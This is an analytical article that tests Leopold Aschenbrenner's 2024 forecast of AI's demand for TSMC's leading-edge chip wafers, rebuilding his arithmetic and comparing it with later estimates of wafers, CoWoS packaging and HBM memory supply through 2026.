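# Aschenbrenner's forecast that AI will take most leading-edge chip output by 2030

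## What the 2024 forecast said and how it was calculated

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the world's AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a guide by the research group Epoch AI. TSMC is a foundry, which means it manufactures chips that other companies design, and it makes smartphone processors as well as AI chips. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast that AI would need about a quarter of TSMC's 2024 capacity for making its most advanced chips by 2026, all of it by 2028 and four times as much by 2030.

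The forecast appears in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner's 165-page essay series on the approach of superintelligent AI. He ended the chapter by hinting to investors that the boom was "still not even close to fully priced in" to shares such as Nvidia's and TSMC's. Son (2026), in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*, dates the launch of Aschenbrenner's own fund to July 2024, a month after the essay. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, reported that the fund reached $45 billion by using borrowed money to bet on memory-chip and data-centre companies, then shrank to $10 billion in July 2026 when chip shares fell and lenders wanted more collateral. Even so, the fund was up 88.5% for the year through September, according to Aschenbrenner's November letter to investors,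 as reported by Dina (2026) in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. Share prices can collapse while chip factories run at full capacity, so the fund's results are poor evidence for or against the forecast.

### How an AI chip is made

Foundries make AI chips on wafers, which are silicon discs 300 mm across that each hold many chips. Each generation of manufacturing process is called a node, with names such as 7 nm, 5 nm and 3 nm (or N7, N5 and N3). A smaller number means a newer process with denser transistors. "Leading-edge" means the newest nodes in volume production, but people differ on which nodes to include. Aschenbrenner counted 7, 5 and 3 nm, though he said 7 nm might be left out. Epoch AI counts only 3 to 5 nm.

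The foundry cuts the finished wafer into rectangular dies. In an AI accelerator, a chip built for training and running AI models, the logic die does the computing. Nvidia's H100, the usual reference point, has a single logic die of 814 mm², a little under 3 cm on a side, surrounded by up to six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to TechPowerUp's report of Nvidia's specifications. HBM feeds data to the logic die fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most HBM and ship it to TSMC.

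TSMC then joins logic and memory in one unit using a process called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, or CoWoS. Epoch AI names logic dies, HBM and CoWoS packaging as the three critical inputs to a frontier AI chip. Aschenbrenner's wafer forecast covers only the logic dies, but he noted that packaging and memory were already the tighter constraints in 2024.

Not every die ends up in a working product. Some fail testing, and when packaging goes wrong the foundry has to throw away a good die along with the memory attached to it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components turns a number of chips into a number of wafers like this:

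wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × share of dies that work × share of packages that work)

Aschenbrenner folded the whole bracket into one number. He took a wafer to yield 35 H100s.

### The forecast table

Aschenbrenner started by estimating AI investment in 2024. Nvidia's data-centre sales were heading for about $25 billion a quarter in the middle of that year, or $100 billion a year, and close to half of a data centre's cost goes on things other than chips. Adding other chip designers, he put the total at $100 billion to $200 billion. He guessed that it would double every year, more slowly than the threefold annual growth he expected for the largest single training clusters. To add up different chips, he used the H100-equivalent, a unit of computing power equal to one H100.

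| Year | Annual AI investment | Accelerators shipped (H100-equivalents) | Wafers needed, as a share of TSMC's 2024 leading-edge capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $150 billion | 5–10 million | 5–10% |
| 2026 | about $500 billion | tens of millions | about 25% |
| 2028 | about $2 trillion | about 100 million | about 100% |
| 2030 | about $8 trillion | many hundreds of millions | 4 times |

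Aschenbrenner labelled all this a rough back-of-the-envelope calculation. The wafer forecast restates the investment forecast in different units. Investment grows slightly more than threefold over the first two years and fourfold over each of the next two intervals, and the wafer column grows in the same steps. Total investment per H100-equivalent works out to about $20,000 in both 2024 (taking the middle of the range) and 2028.

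### Rebuilding the wafer share

In a footnote to the table, Aschenbrenner estimated that TSMC had capacity for over 150,000 wafers a month at 5 nm, a further 100,000 at 3 nm once production finished ramping up, and "likely another 150k or so" at 7 nm. That makes 400,000 a month, or 4.8 million a year. Without 7 nm, the total is 250,000 a month, or 3.0 million a year. Each later row of the table compares demand with these fixed 2024 totals.

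At 35 chips per wafer, 5 million H100s need about 143,000 wafers and 10 million need about 286,000, which Aschenbrenner rounded to 150,000 and 300,000 wafers a year. The rounded figures are 3–6% of the base that includes 7 nm and 5–10% of the base that excludes it. His table gives the 5–10% range.

Aschenbrenner did not show the same working for later years, but it can be repeated. In 2028, 100 million H100-equivalents need about 2.9 million wafers, which is 95% of the base without 7 nm and 60% of the base with it, so "about 100%" fits the narrower base. The 2026 row fits either base, since a quarter of each gives tens of millions of H100-equivalents (26 million or 42 million). For 2030, four times the narrower base is 12 million wafers a year, or 420 million H100-equivalents. Dividing $8 trillion by that number gives about $19,000 each, in line with the earlier rows. The later rows therefore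 make most sense as shares of the narrower base of 250,000 wafers a month, although the footnote also gives the larger total.

That base matches later estimates well if it is read as TSMC's pace at the end of 2024. Epoch AI divides the revenue TSMC discloses for each node by an estimated price per wafer, about $20,000 at 3 nm and $17,500 at 5 nm. By this method, TSMC shipped about 2.2 million wafers at these nodes in 2024, a quarter less than the 3.0 million in Aschenbrenner's base. The whole shortfall came in the first three quarters, and it narrowed each quarter as 3 nm production grew. In the last quarter, TSMC shipped about 300,000 wafers at 3 nm and 453,000 at 5 nm, or 251,000 a month, almost exactly the 250,000 a month in Aschenbrenner's base.

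### Does investment double every year?

Strict doubling from $150 billion would give $9.6 trillion in 2030, so the table's figure is slightly lower than its own rule implies. The forecast depends almost entirely on that rule. If the doublings fall one year behind, demand in 2030 is twice the 2024 base instead of four times. TSMC expected AI to grow by about 50% a year, a rate Aschenbrenner called "glacial". Six years at that rate would multiply demand by 11, taking AI from 5–10% of the 2024 base to 57–114% of it. Changing only the growth rate can therefore reduce the result to a quarter of the headline figure.

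Aschenbrenner defended the pace he forecast with revenue projections and a historical comparison. He extrapolated AI revenue at a large technology company to $100 billion a year by about mid-2026. He also noted that Nvidia's rival AMD forecast a $400 billion accelerator market for 2027, which implies over $700 billion of total AI spending. His own forecast of that spending was $1 trillion, about 3% of American GDP. For scale, he cited the British railway boom of the 1840s, when private railway investment over the decade totaled about 40% of one year's GDP.

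These comparisons support the 2027 figures reasonably well, but they support the 2030 figures much less. Annual investment in the table is eight times as high by then, close to 30% of American GDP at its 2024 size. The closest peacetime parallel he offered was China, which has put more than 40% of its GDP into investment of every kind for two decades. The 2030 row depends on his expectation that AI will do a good part of the world's office work, for which employers pay tens of trillions of dollars a year. Someone who doubts that AI will earn that kind of money by 2030 has no reason to accept the fourfold figure, even if the wafer arithmetic is sound.

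### How much computing comes off a wafer?

Aschenbrenner's figure of 35 H100s per wafer is cautious. Cerebras, which compares its own wafer-sized chip with ordinary ones, counts 72 full dies of the H100's size on a 300 mm wafer. It also cites a reported defect rate at 5 nm of about 0.001 per mm², or about 59 defects across those 72 dies. If defects fell at random, about 44% of the dies, or 32 per wafer, would have none. But designers build in spare cores, so a die with a flaw can still be good enough to sell. Epoch AI puts typical die yields at advanced nodes between 50% and 85%. With 97% of packages surviving, that gives 35 to 59 finished chips per wafer, so Aschenbrenner's figure is at the bottom of the range.

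A larger question is whether computing power per wafer stays at the H100's level. Epoch AI finds that raw performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, but a chip can become faster by containing more silicon. Aschenbrenner described the B100, the H100's successor, as effectively two H100s stapled together. It counts as two H100-equivalents or a bit more, but it uses about twice the wafer area, so most of the gain disappears when performance is measured per wafer.

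Other gains do get more work out of each square millimetre of chip. A newer node packs more transistors into the same area, and in 2026 Nvidia has been moving from its Blackwell chips, made on a 5 nm-class process, to Rubin, made on a 3 nm one, according to the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis. Better designs and less precise arithmetic also help, although Epoch AI thinks most of the easy gains from lower precision were gone by 2025. The table below shows how such gains would change the 2028 row, for the same 100 million H100-equivalents.

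| H100-equivalents per wafer | Wafers needed | Share of 2024 base without 7 nm | Share of 2024 base with 7 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 (Aschenbrenner) | 2.9 million | 95% | 60% |
| 59 (H100 at high yields) | 1.7 million | 56% | 35% |
| 70 (twice the computing power) | 1.4 million | 48% | 30% |
| 140 (four times) | 0.7 million | 24% | 15% |

Each doubling of the computing power per wafer halves the number of wafers needed for the same amount of computing, so two doublings would lower the 2028 figure to the level forecast for 2026.

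The halving holds only if buyers want a fixed amount of computing, but Aschenbrenner started from a fixed amount of money. At 35 chips per wafer and $20,000 per chip, each wafer accounts for about $700,000 of investment. If a wafer of newer chips does twice the work and still accounts for $700,000, then $2 trillion still pays for 2.9 million wafers, and buyers get 200 million H100-equivalents instead of 100 million. Wafer demand falls short of the table only to the extent that chip designers and data-centre builders charge more per wafer as the chips improve. If they charge much more, the industry could reach the table's investment and accelerator figures with far fewer wafers than the table lists.

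Aschenbrenner did expect computing to get cheaper. In a separate table for the largest single training cluster, he priced 100 million H100-equivalents in 2030 at a little over $1 trillion, or about $10,000 each. At that price, $8 trillion would buy up to 800 million, which still fits "many hundreds of millions", and 12 million wafers would be enough if each yielded 67. The 2030 row is therefore consistent with a doubling of computing power per wafer, but the 2028 row is not, because it gives a single round figure of 100 million.

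### Idle phones and three separate claims

Aschenbrenner thought that AI could grow for some years by taking over chip production from other products. AI companies can do this by outbidding phone makers for the next year's wafers. He put smartphones at close to half of leading-edge chip demand and, crediting the researcher Carl Shulman, observed that most of this silicon sits idle in people's pockets. An accelerator in a data centre runs day and night near full power, so moving a wafer from phones to AI adds a great deal of power demand without any increase in chip production. He meant this to explain why electricity would run short before chip-making capacity did.

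The forecast needs careful testing because it combines claims, some of which could prove true while others prove false. Aschenbrenner explicitly claims that AI's demand for wafers will reach four times the 2024 base by 2030. This is a claim about quantity, and the base stays the same however much TSMC builds.

Aschenbrenner never put a number on the separate claim that AI will take most of the leading-edge wafers actually made in 2030. AI's share depends on how much other customers use as well as on AI demand. If phone makers and other customers keep using about nine-tenths of the 2024 base, as they did in 2024, and AI uses four times the base, total output would have to be about 4.9 times the base and AI's share would be roughly 80%. If other customers grew until total output reached eight times the base, the same AI demand would be half of output. If TSMC added no capacity, AI could still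 take 80% of output by crowding out phones, but it would be using only 0.8 times the base, a fifth of what Aschenbrenner forecast. A high AI share in some later year is therefore weak evidence for the fourfold figure.

The 2024 factories could not produce four times the 2024 base, even if other customers gave up their share, and Aschenbrenner thought TSMC would need dozens of large new ones. TSMC's revenue had roughly doubled in five years, which is about 15% growth a year. Reaching 4.9 times the base in six years takes 30% a year, which agrees with his remark that TSMC would have to expand at least twice as fast as before.

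## AI's share of leading-edge wafers since 2024

AI accelerators used about 6% of the 2024 leading-edge wafer base, excluding 7 nm, in 2024 and 13% in 2025. In 2026 AI chips probably used between a third and a half, compared with the quarter Aschenbrenner forecast. These are estimates, because TSMC does not publish how many wafers each customer buys. Published figures for AI's share range from 7% to 86%, mostly because they measure different things.

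### Counting wafers from chip sales

Epoch AI estimates how many wafers were needed for the chips that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design. It estimates sales, mainly by dividing revenue by likely prices, adds chips that were built but not sold, and uses die sizes and yields to convert the total to wafers. Epoch AI estimates that new US export rules left Nvidia with 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20s, a chip designed for China, and that Nvidia also had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025.

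Epoch calculates the share by dividing the four designers' wafer use by the world's supply of 3–5 nm wafers. To estimate that supply, it scales up its revenue-based estimate of TSMC's output, assuming that TSMC has about 90% of world capacity. A foundry makes the logic die months before the finished chip ships. In March 2026 Epoch assumed a lag of roughly 16 weeks, so it compared chips produced in 2025 with wafers made from about September 2024 to August 2025. It approximated the supply for that period as a third of 2024's output plus two-thirds of 2025's, or 3.2–3.5 million wafers. The four designers used about 12% of them.

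Most of the inputs are uncertain, so Epoch gives each one a low, a likely and a high value. It then runs the calculation 10,000 times, each time picking random values for these inputs and favouring the likelier ones. Epoch reports the median and the range that holds the middle 90% of results. Because it picks each value independently, errors partly cancel. If Epoch has misjudged several yields in the same direction, the true share could fall outside the range.

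Epoch AI has also published inconsistent figures. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives about 11% for both 2024 and 2025, while the methodology for the same data gives 7.1% for 2024 and about 10% for 2025. Timing probably explains most of the gap for 2025, since the methodology uses a 10-week lag and so compares AI's wafers with more of 2025's larger output. The gap for 2024 matters more, because whether AI's share rose at all depends on which 2024 figure is right.

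Epoch's cost data support the lower figure. The four designers spent $3.1 billion on logic wafers in 2024, enough for about 177,000 wafers at $17,500 each, or 7% of that year's supply. In 2025 they spent $7.0 billion, enough for about 400,000 wafers, or 10% of supply. AI's use of wafers more than doubled, but its share rose by less than half because TSMC was making far more wafers. Aschenbrenner estimated that AI used 150,000 to 300,000 wafers in 2024, so 177,000 is near the bottom of his range.

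### Why the published shares differ

SemiAnalysis, which models wafer demand by customer and node, forecast in March 2026 that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Its definition of AI includes the ordinary processors that run alongside accelerators and the networking chips that connect them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* leaves out both, as well as accelerators from smaller designers such as Meta and Microsoft.

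The choice of node makes a bigger difference to AI's share. The main accelerator families, including Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3, are converging on N3 in 2026. N5 wafer output is still larger than N3 output, and AI uses a smaller share of it. The year also matters. According to Epoch, Apple alone probably used more N3 wafers in 2025 than the four AI designers combined.

High-performance computing made up 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but that category includes processors for PCs and ordinary servers. TSMC said AI accelerators alone made up a high-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue. This is well above Epoch's figure of 10–12% of wafers for the same year, even though TSMC's total revenue includes sales of older chips unrelated to AI. Packaging accounts for much of the difference. Epoch estimates that the four designers spent $8.3 billion on CoWoS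 packaging in 2025, more than they spent on logic wafers, while phone chips don't use it.

| Source | Period | What counts as AI | Measured against | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2024 | Accelerators from four designers | World 3–5 nm wafers | 7% or 11% |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | Accelerators from four designers | World 3–5 nm wafers | 10–12% |
| TSMC | 2025 | Accelerators | TSMC's revenue | High teens |
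| SemiAnalysis | 2026 | Accelerators, host processors, networking | TSMC's N3 wafers | Just under 60% |
| SemiAnalysis | 2027 | Accelerators, host processors, networking | TSMC's N3 wafers | 86% |

*AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues* (Prickett Morgan, 2026) put AI's share of TSMC's revenue at about a third by mid-2026. That is up from the high teens, although the two figures may not cover the same chips.

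### An estimate for 2026

Epoch's shares stop at the end of 2025 and SemiAnalysis's cover only one node, so neither can be compared directly with Aschenbrenner's 25%. Combining them gives a rough figure for 2026 that neither organisation has published.

SemiAnalysis counted about 385,000 N3 wafers in the last quarter of 2025, or 128,000 a month. TSMC has added capacity since, so at an assumed average of 155,000 a month, 2026 output would be 1.86 million wafers. AI's share, just under 60%, would be about 1.1 million.

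AI chips made on N5 add to the N3 count. SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia's N5-class Blackwell to outsell Rubin in 2026. Most of the 400,000 wafers that the four designers used in 2025 were N5, so the table below adds either half or all of that number. Its figure for total output, 4.3 million wafers a year, combines N3 output with an assumed 200,000 N5 wafers a month, which is close to the rate at the end of 2025.

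| AI wafers counted | Number in 2026 | Share of 2024 base without 7 nm | Share of 2024 base with 7 nm | Share of actual 2026 output at N5 and N3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N3 only | 1.1 million | 37% | 23% | 26% |
| N3 plus 200,000 at N5 | 1.3 million | 43% | 27% | 30% |
| N3 plus 400,000 at N5 | 1.5 million | 50% | 31% | 35% |

Aschenbrenner's 25% was therefore about right for the wider base and too low for the narrower base, which fits the later rows of his table better. The comparison somewhat overstates AI's share, because his forecast covers only accelerators. If host processors and networking chips make up a fifth of AI's N3 wafers, the N3-only figure falls from 37% to 29% of the narrower base.

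The weakest input is N3 output, and TSMC's results suggest that 155,000 wafers a month could be too low. N3 brought in 30% of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 (TSMC, 2026) and 33% in the third, according to *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%* (黃, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. TSMC's total revenue rose from $40.2 billion to $46.7 billion between the two quarters. If wafers make up about 85% of revenue, as they did in late 2025, Epoch's price of $20,000 per N3 wafer implies output of roughly 170,000 a month in the second quarter and 220,000 in the third.

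Higher prices could account for part of that, but S&P Global (2026) attributed TSMC's better-than-expected second quarter mainly to volume, with wafer prices below analysts' expectations. At 195,000 N3 wafers a month, the average of the two quarters, AI would use about 1.4 million of them, or 46% of the narrower base. Its share of actual output would be about 29%, barely higher than before, because total output grows too.

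SemiAnalysis forecasts that AI will use 86% of N3 output in 2027, which would be another large increase. Even if N3 output stayed at 155,000 wafers a month, AI would use 1.6 million N3 wafers that year, or 53% of the narrower base, not counting AI chips made on N5 or N2. The figure in Aschenbrenner's table for 2028 is 100%.

### Investment and chips shipped in 2026

The wafer estimate depends on a model SemiAnalysis built in March. The other columns of Aschenbrenner's table can serve as a check. For 2026, he expected about $500 billion of AI investment and tens of millions of H100-equivalents.

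Investment has probably passed Aschenbrenner's figure. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose 117% from a year earlier in the results it published in August (Kelly, 2026, *'Now, compute is revenue'*). According to Epoch AI's sales data, buyers spent about $35 billion on Nvidia's accelerators in the comparable quarter of 2025. If accelerator sales grew as fast as the whole division, they reached roughly $76 billion a year later. Broadcom, which helps Google produce its TPUs, sold another $16.7 billion of AI chips in its third fiscal quarter, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*.

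Together that is about $370 billion a year for chips from two suppliers. Aschenbrenner assumed that chips make up slightly more than half of a data centre's cost, which would put total investment at around $700 billion a year. The calendar-year total will be lower because spending rose through 2026, but it would have to be much lower to fall short of $500 billion. Amazon alone planned $200 billion of capital spending for the year, though some of that is unrelated to AI.

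In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed an analysis showing that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. For Aschenbrenner's forecast to hold, investment must keep doubling for four more years, and these companies can no longer expect to fund that from their current businesses.

Shipments of computing power also fit the forecast. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts each chip into H100-equivalents by comparing peak 8-bit operations per second. Its quarterly estimates add up to about 5.3 million H100-equivalents for 2024, near the bottom of Aschenbrenner's range of 5–10 million. The corrected total is slightly lower, because Epoch AI later cut its estimate of Trainium2 chips from 2.5 million to 1.4 million, according to its *Changelog*.

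According to Epoch AI, designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in all by the end of 2025. Subtracting earlier sales leaves roughly 13 million for 2025. Epoch's Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the number sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, about 33 million would be sold in 2026. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, You estimates that Google's chips alone accounted for 2 million in the third quarter.

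Dividing Epoch's H100-equivalents by its wafer counts gives about 30 per wafer in both 2024 and 2025, close to Aschenbrenner's 35. Moving to N3 does not necessarily raise this number. SemiAnalysis's figures imply about 14 finished TPU v7 chips per N3 wafer, each counted as 2.3 H100-equivalents, or about 32 per wafer.

At 30 H100-equivalents per wafer, 33 million would need 1.1 million wafers, or 37% of the narrower base, for accelerators alone. Rubin could lower that share if it gets more computing from the same silicon. If the average for 2026 rose to 45 per wafer, accelerators would need about 730,000 wafers, or 24% of the narrower base, which is almost exactly what Aschenbrenner forecast. The main uncertainty is whether his 2026 forecast was about right or too low.

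### Where AI's extra wafers come from

TSMC's output at N5 and N3 rose from about 2.2 million wafers to 3.4 million in 2025, but the four AI designers took only about 220,000 of the extra 1.2 million. In 2026 AI is probably taking most of the growth, because the estimate above leaves 2.8–3.2 million wafers for everyone else, about the same as the 3 million they used in 2025.

AI leaves much less room for other chips on N3. SemiAnalysis counted about 1.2 million N3 wafers in 2025, mostly for phones and PCs. In 2026, the 40% of N3 wafers not used for AI comes to only about 760,000, even though TSMC is making far more N3 wafers in total.

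AI companies can outbid phone makers because logic wafers are a small part of an accelerator's production cost. In 2025 the four designers spent $52 billion on components, including $7.0 billion on wafers. Doubling wafer prices would have raised the total by about 13%, which is easy to absorb when buyers cannot get enough chips.

TSMC decides how much capacity each customer gets rather than simply auctioning it, and SemiAnalysis thinks AI has clear priority in 2026. AI dies are large and need expensive packaging, so TSMC earns more from each chip. AI companies also commit to purchases years ahead, while the phone market has stopped growing.

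TSMC has almost no idle capacity to allocate. Its factories ran at 96.6% of capacity in the second quarter, according to S&P Global. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) described 3 nm capacity as scarce and fiercely contested. SemiAnalysis expected TSMC to run its N3 lines above their rated capacity in the second half of the year and to move some production steps to other factories.

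Weak phone sales free some wafers for AI without AI companies having to outbid phone companies. Rising memory prices make phones more expensive, so fewer people buy them. Phone companies had placed orders expecting slight growth in 2026, but in March SemiAnalysis saw signs of a fall of more than 10%. It estimated phone demand for N3 at 437,000 wafers for the year. Giving a quarter of those to AI would let TSMC make about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs, or 1.5 million more TPU v7s, if there were enough memory and packaging.

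Those chips amount to only about 109,000 wafers, a tenth of what AI already uses on N3. Taking every phone wafer would raise AI's N3 supply by only 40%. SemiAnalysis expects AI to have 86% of N3 in 2027, and the remaining 14% would be too little for AI's use of the node to double again.

Phones are also moving to newer nodes, where AI's share may be much smaller. SemiAnalysis has modelled Apple as taking 48% of N2 output and 67% of output at A14, a later node. TSMC plans to put A14 into volume production in 2028, according to 张, in *台积电法说会*. Phones and PCs also filled N3 when it started shipping in 2023, and AI became the majority customer only in 2026. N2 grew from 3% to 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue between the second and third quarters, so it will soon significantly affect any measure of leading-edge output. AI companies may move to N2 sooner than they did to N3, since AMD already uses it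 for the main computing dies in its MI400 accelerators. But if Apple does take two-thirds of A14, AI can have at most one-third of TSMC's newest node, whatever its share of N3.

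## Packaging and memory limits on AI chip production

AI companies can get more logic wafers by outbidding phone makers, but they have almost nobody left to outbid for CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expected these two components to limit AI chip production in the near term, because both are specialised to AI and little capacity existed before the boom. He also thought they would be comparatively "easy" to expand. He was right on both points about packaging, which TSMC has expanded about ninefold in three years without meeting demand, but memory has been much harder to expand.

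Epoch AI first estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025, compared with about 12% of leading-edge logic wafers. Its components explorer, launched in May 2026, puts their share of CoWoS capacity at roughly 80–85% after the shortage eased. Timing explains much of the difference. The first estimate covers roughly November 2024 to November 2025, so it includes more of the months when capacity was tight. The four designers used 98% of capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025, then 83–86% for the rest of the year. Epoch AI now puts their share for calendar 2025 at 87%. Some of the remaining capacity went to AI chips from other designers.

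### How CoWoS joins logic and memory

Ordinary packaging can't fit enough wires between a logic die and its memory. TSMC therefore puts them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that carries wiring but no transistors. SemiAnalysis' *AI Expansion* describes the steps for the standard version of CoWoS:

1. TSMC etches deep holes into a blank wafer, fills them with copper and builds layers of wiring on top.
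2. It places tested logic dies and HBM stacks on the wafer and heats it, so that tiny solder bumps join them to the wiring.
3. It fills the gaps with resin, turns the wafer over and grinds down the back until the copper shows.
4. It adds larger solder bumps to the back and cuts the wafer into separate interposers, each carrying its own dies.
5. It mounts each interposer on a substrate, which connects the package to the circuit board.

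A CoWoS wafer is therefore a wafer of interposers, separate from the wafers that supply the logic dies. The number of accelerators it yields depends on the size of the package:

accelerators = CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer × share of packages that work

Epoch AI estimates packages per wafer by laying out the dies and memory stacks, treating each stack as an 11 mm square, and counting how many of the resulting rectangles fit on the wafer. An H100 with three stacks on either side of its die takes up about 48 by 33 mm. With a 3 mm margin at the wafer's edge, 32 of these fit. Nvidia's Blackwell has two dies, each about the size of the H100's, and eight stacks. Together these take up about 53 by 52 mm, so only 17 fit. Real packages also need gaps between the parts, which lowers both counts a little.

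If 97% of packages work, 70,000 CoWoS wafers a month can produce about 2.2 million H100s or 1.15 million Blackwells. The number of logic dies per wafer is nearly the same in both cases, with 32 for H100s and 34 for Blackwells.

Packages are still getting larger. Chipmakers measure them in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, about 858 mm². According to TrendForce's *Advanced Packaging* (2026), TSMC is mass-producing 5.5-reticle packages with yields above 98% and expects to pass 14 reticles by 2029. A wafer fits about ten 5.5-reticle packages, but only three 14-reticle packages.

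### How fast TSMC has expanded packaging

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so the figures below come from analysts and trade reports.

| End of year | CoWoS wafers a month | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Estimate |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Estimate |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Estimate |
| 2026 | About 130,000 | Expected |
| 2027 | At least 200,000 | Reported target |
| 2028 | About 260,000 | Reported plan |

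In May 2024, a month before Aschenbrenner's essay, TSMC planned to more than quadruple its 2023 CoWoS packaging capacity by the end of 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC More Ambitious on CoWoS Capacity Expansion, Targeting 60% CAGR by 2026* (2024). That would be roughly 60,000 wafers a month, a level TSMC passed a year early.

TSMC has kept raising its plans since then. In March, Zeng's *Foundry 2.0* (2026) gave a target of 125,000 a month. In July, Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) cited a Taiwanese trade report that TSMC would pass 130,000 by the end of the year, instead of the 110,000 it had originally planned. Some in the industry expected 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of 2027. If they are right, the 2028 figure, from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), would mean a slowdown.

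Packaging plants are cheaper and quicker to equip than chip factories. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's TeraFab semiconductor project could cost $5 trillion* puts an advanced packaging plant at $2 billion to $3.5 billion per phase, compared with at least $20 billion for a memory factory. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* that packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive. A new logic wafer factory takes two to four years to build. TSMC is spending only 10–20% of its 2026 capital budget on packaging, testing, mask making and other items combined.

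### Which component ran short, and when

CoWoS packaging was the main limit on AI chip production in 2023, and its supply was tightest in late 2024 and early 2025. As TSMC added packaging capacity during 2025, memory became the main limit. The four designers bought 64–68% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value in 2024, and 97% in the last quarter of 2025.

AI chips now need much more memory. Nvidia's H100 has 80 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), while its B300, a later Blackwell model, has 288 GB. HBM supply fell short of demand even though US export controls shut Chinese buyers out of most of the market from December 2024, which left more for American designers.

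In 2026 N3 wafers became scarce as well. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, described logic and memory as particularly tight in May. It cited SemiAnalysis's view that CoWoS was "tight but easing", but also noted that analysts had cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million because of a reported lack of CoWoS.

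A million TPUs would need about 60,000 CoWoS wafers, assuming their packages are about the size of Blackwell's. That is only about 5% of TSMC's likely CoWoS output for the year, so Google's problem was partly that other customers had booked capacity first. TrendForce reports that Nvidia spotted the shortages early and booked wafers, packaging and memory in advance, while Google was slower to secure critical components.

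The easing did not last. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that packaging was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that CoWoS, N3 and N2 were all still in short supply in September. By late October, TSMC was considering raising CoWoS prices by up to 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, though TSMC had not confirmed this.

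Accelerators also face new competition for packaging. AI agents need more ordinary processors, and Morgan Stanley expects this demand to increase AMD's use of CoWoS in 2027 and reduce Nvidia's share (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*).

### Other ways to package AI chips

Some customers are sending packaging work to specialist companies such as Amkor and SPIL. These companies still depend on a foundry such as Taiwan's UMC for the silicon interposers, so the work still requires some chip factory capacity.

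Intel's EMIB replaces the full interposer with small silicon bridges, embedded in the substrate only where two dies need to exchange data. This uses less silicon and could cost less. The newest version, EMIB-T, is due to exceed eight reticles in 2026 and twelve by 2028. TrendForce's *AI Boom Drives Demand for Ultra-Large Packaging* (2025) found that some cloud companies were considering EMIB because their chips needed larger packages. Intel is preparing for high-volume production to supply customers in 2027, but EMIB-T's performance and reliability are unproven at that scale.

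Wei welcomed EMIB-T despite the competition. TSMC earns most of its money from making wafers, and customers will buy more of them if someone else can package the dies.

TSMC is also developing CoPoS, a method that replaces the round wafer with a square panel 310 mm on each side. A panel has about 36% more area than a wafer, and rectangular packages waste less of it at the edges. With the same kind of layout as before, a panel holds about 16 5.5-reticle packages or six 14-reticle packages, while a wafer holds ten or three. TrendForce's *TSMC Accelerates CoPoS Development* (2026) expects pilot production in 2027 and mass production in the second half of 2028. CoPoS therefore can't do much to help meet Aschenbrenner's 2028 forecast, but it could help a good deal with the one for 2030.

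### Why memory is harder to expand

HBM is made from DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers. Memory makers stack several DRAM dies and connect them vertically. The result takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as standard DRAM, because the vertical connections and extra circuitry leave less room for data on each die. Stacking also wastes good dies, because one fault can ruin the whole stack. If each layer of a twelve-layer stack has a 99% chance of surviving, 89% of the stacks will work.

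Memory makers can produce more HBM by converting existing lines, but each extra gigabyte leaves three or four fewer gigabytes for the rest of the market. Some DRAM prices rose more than 600% in 2025. Improvements in memory density have stalled over the past decade, so the industry has to build more factories to make much more memory.

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron had good reasons not to build new memory factories sooner. Demand for memory can change much faster than companies can build factories, so those that invest during a shortage often finish building during a glut. Repeated gluts helped reduce the number of significant producers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three today. After the pandemic, customers ordered more chips than they needed to make sure they got enough, and chipmakers who believed the orders built too much. The memory companies then cut investment in new factories in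 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money, just as AI demand was taking off.

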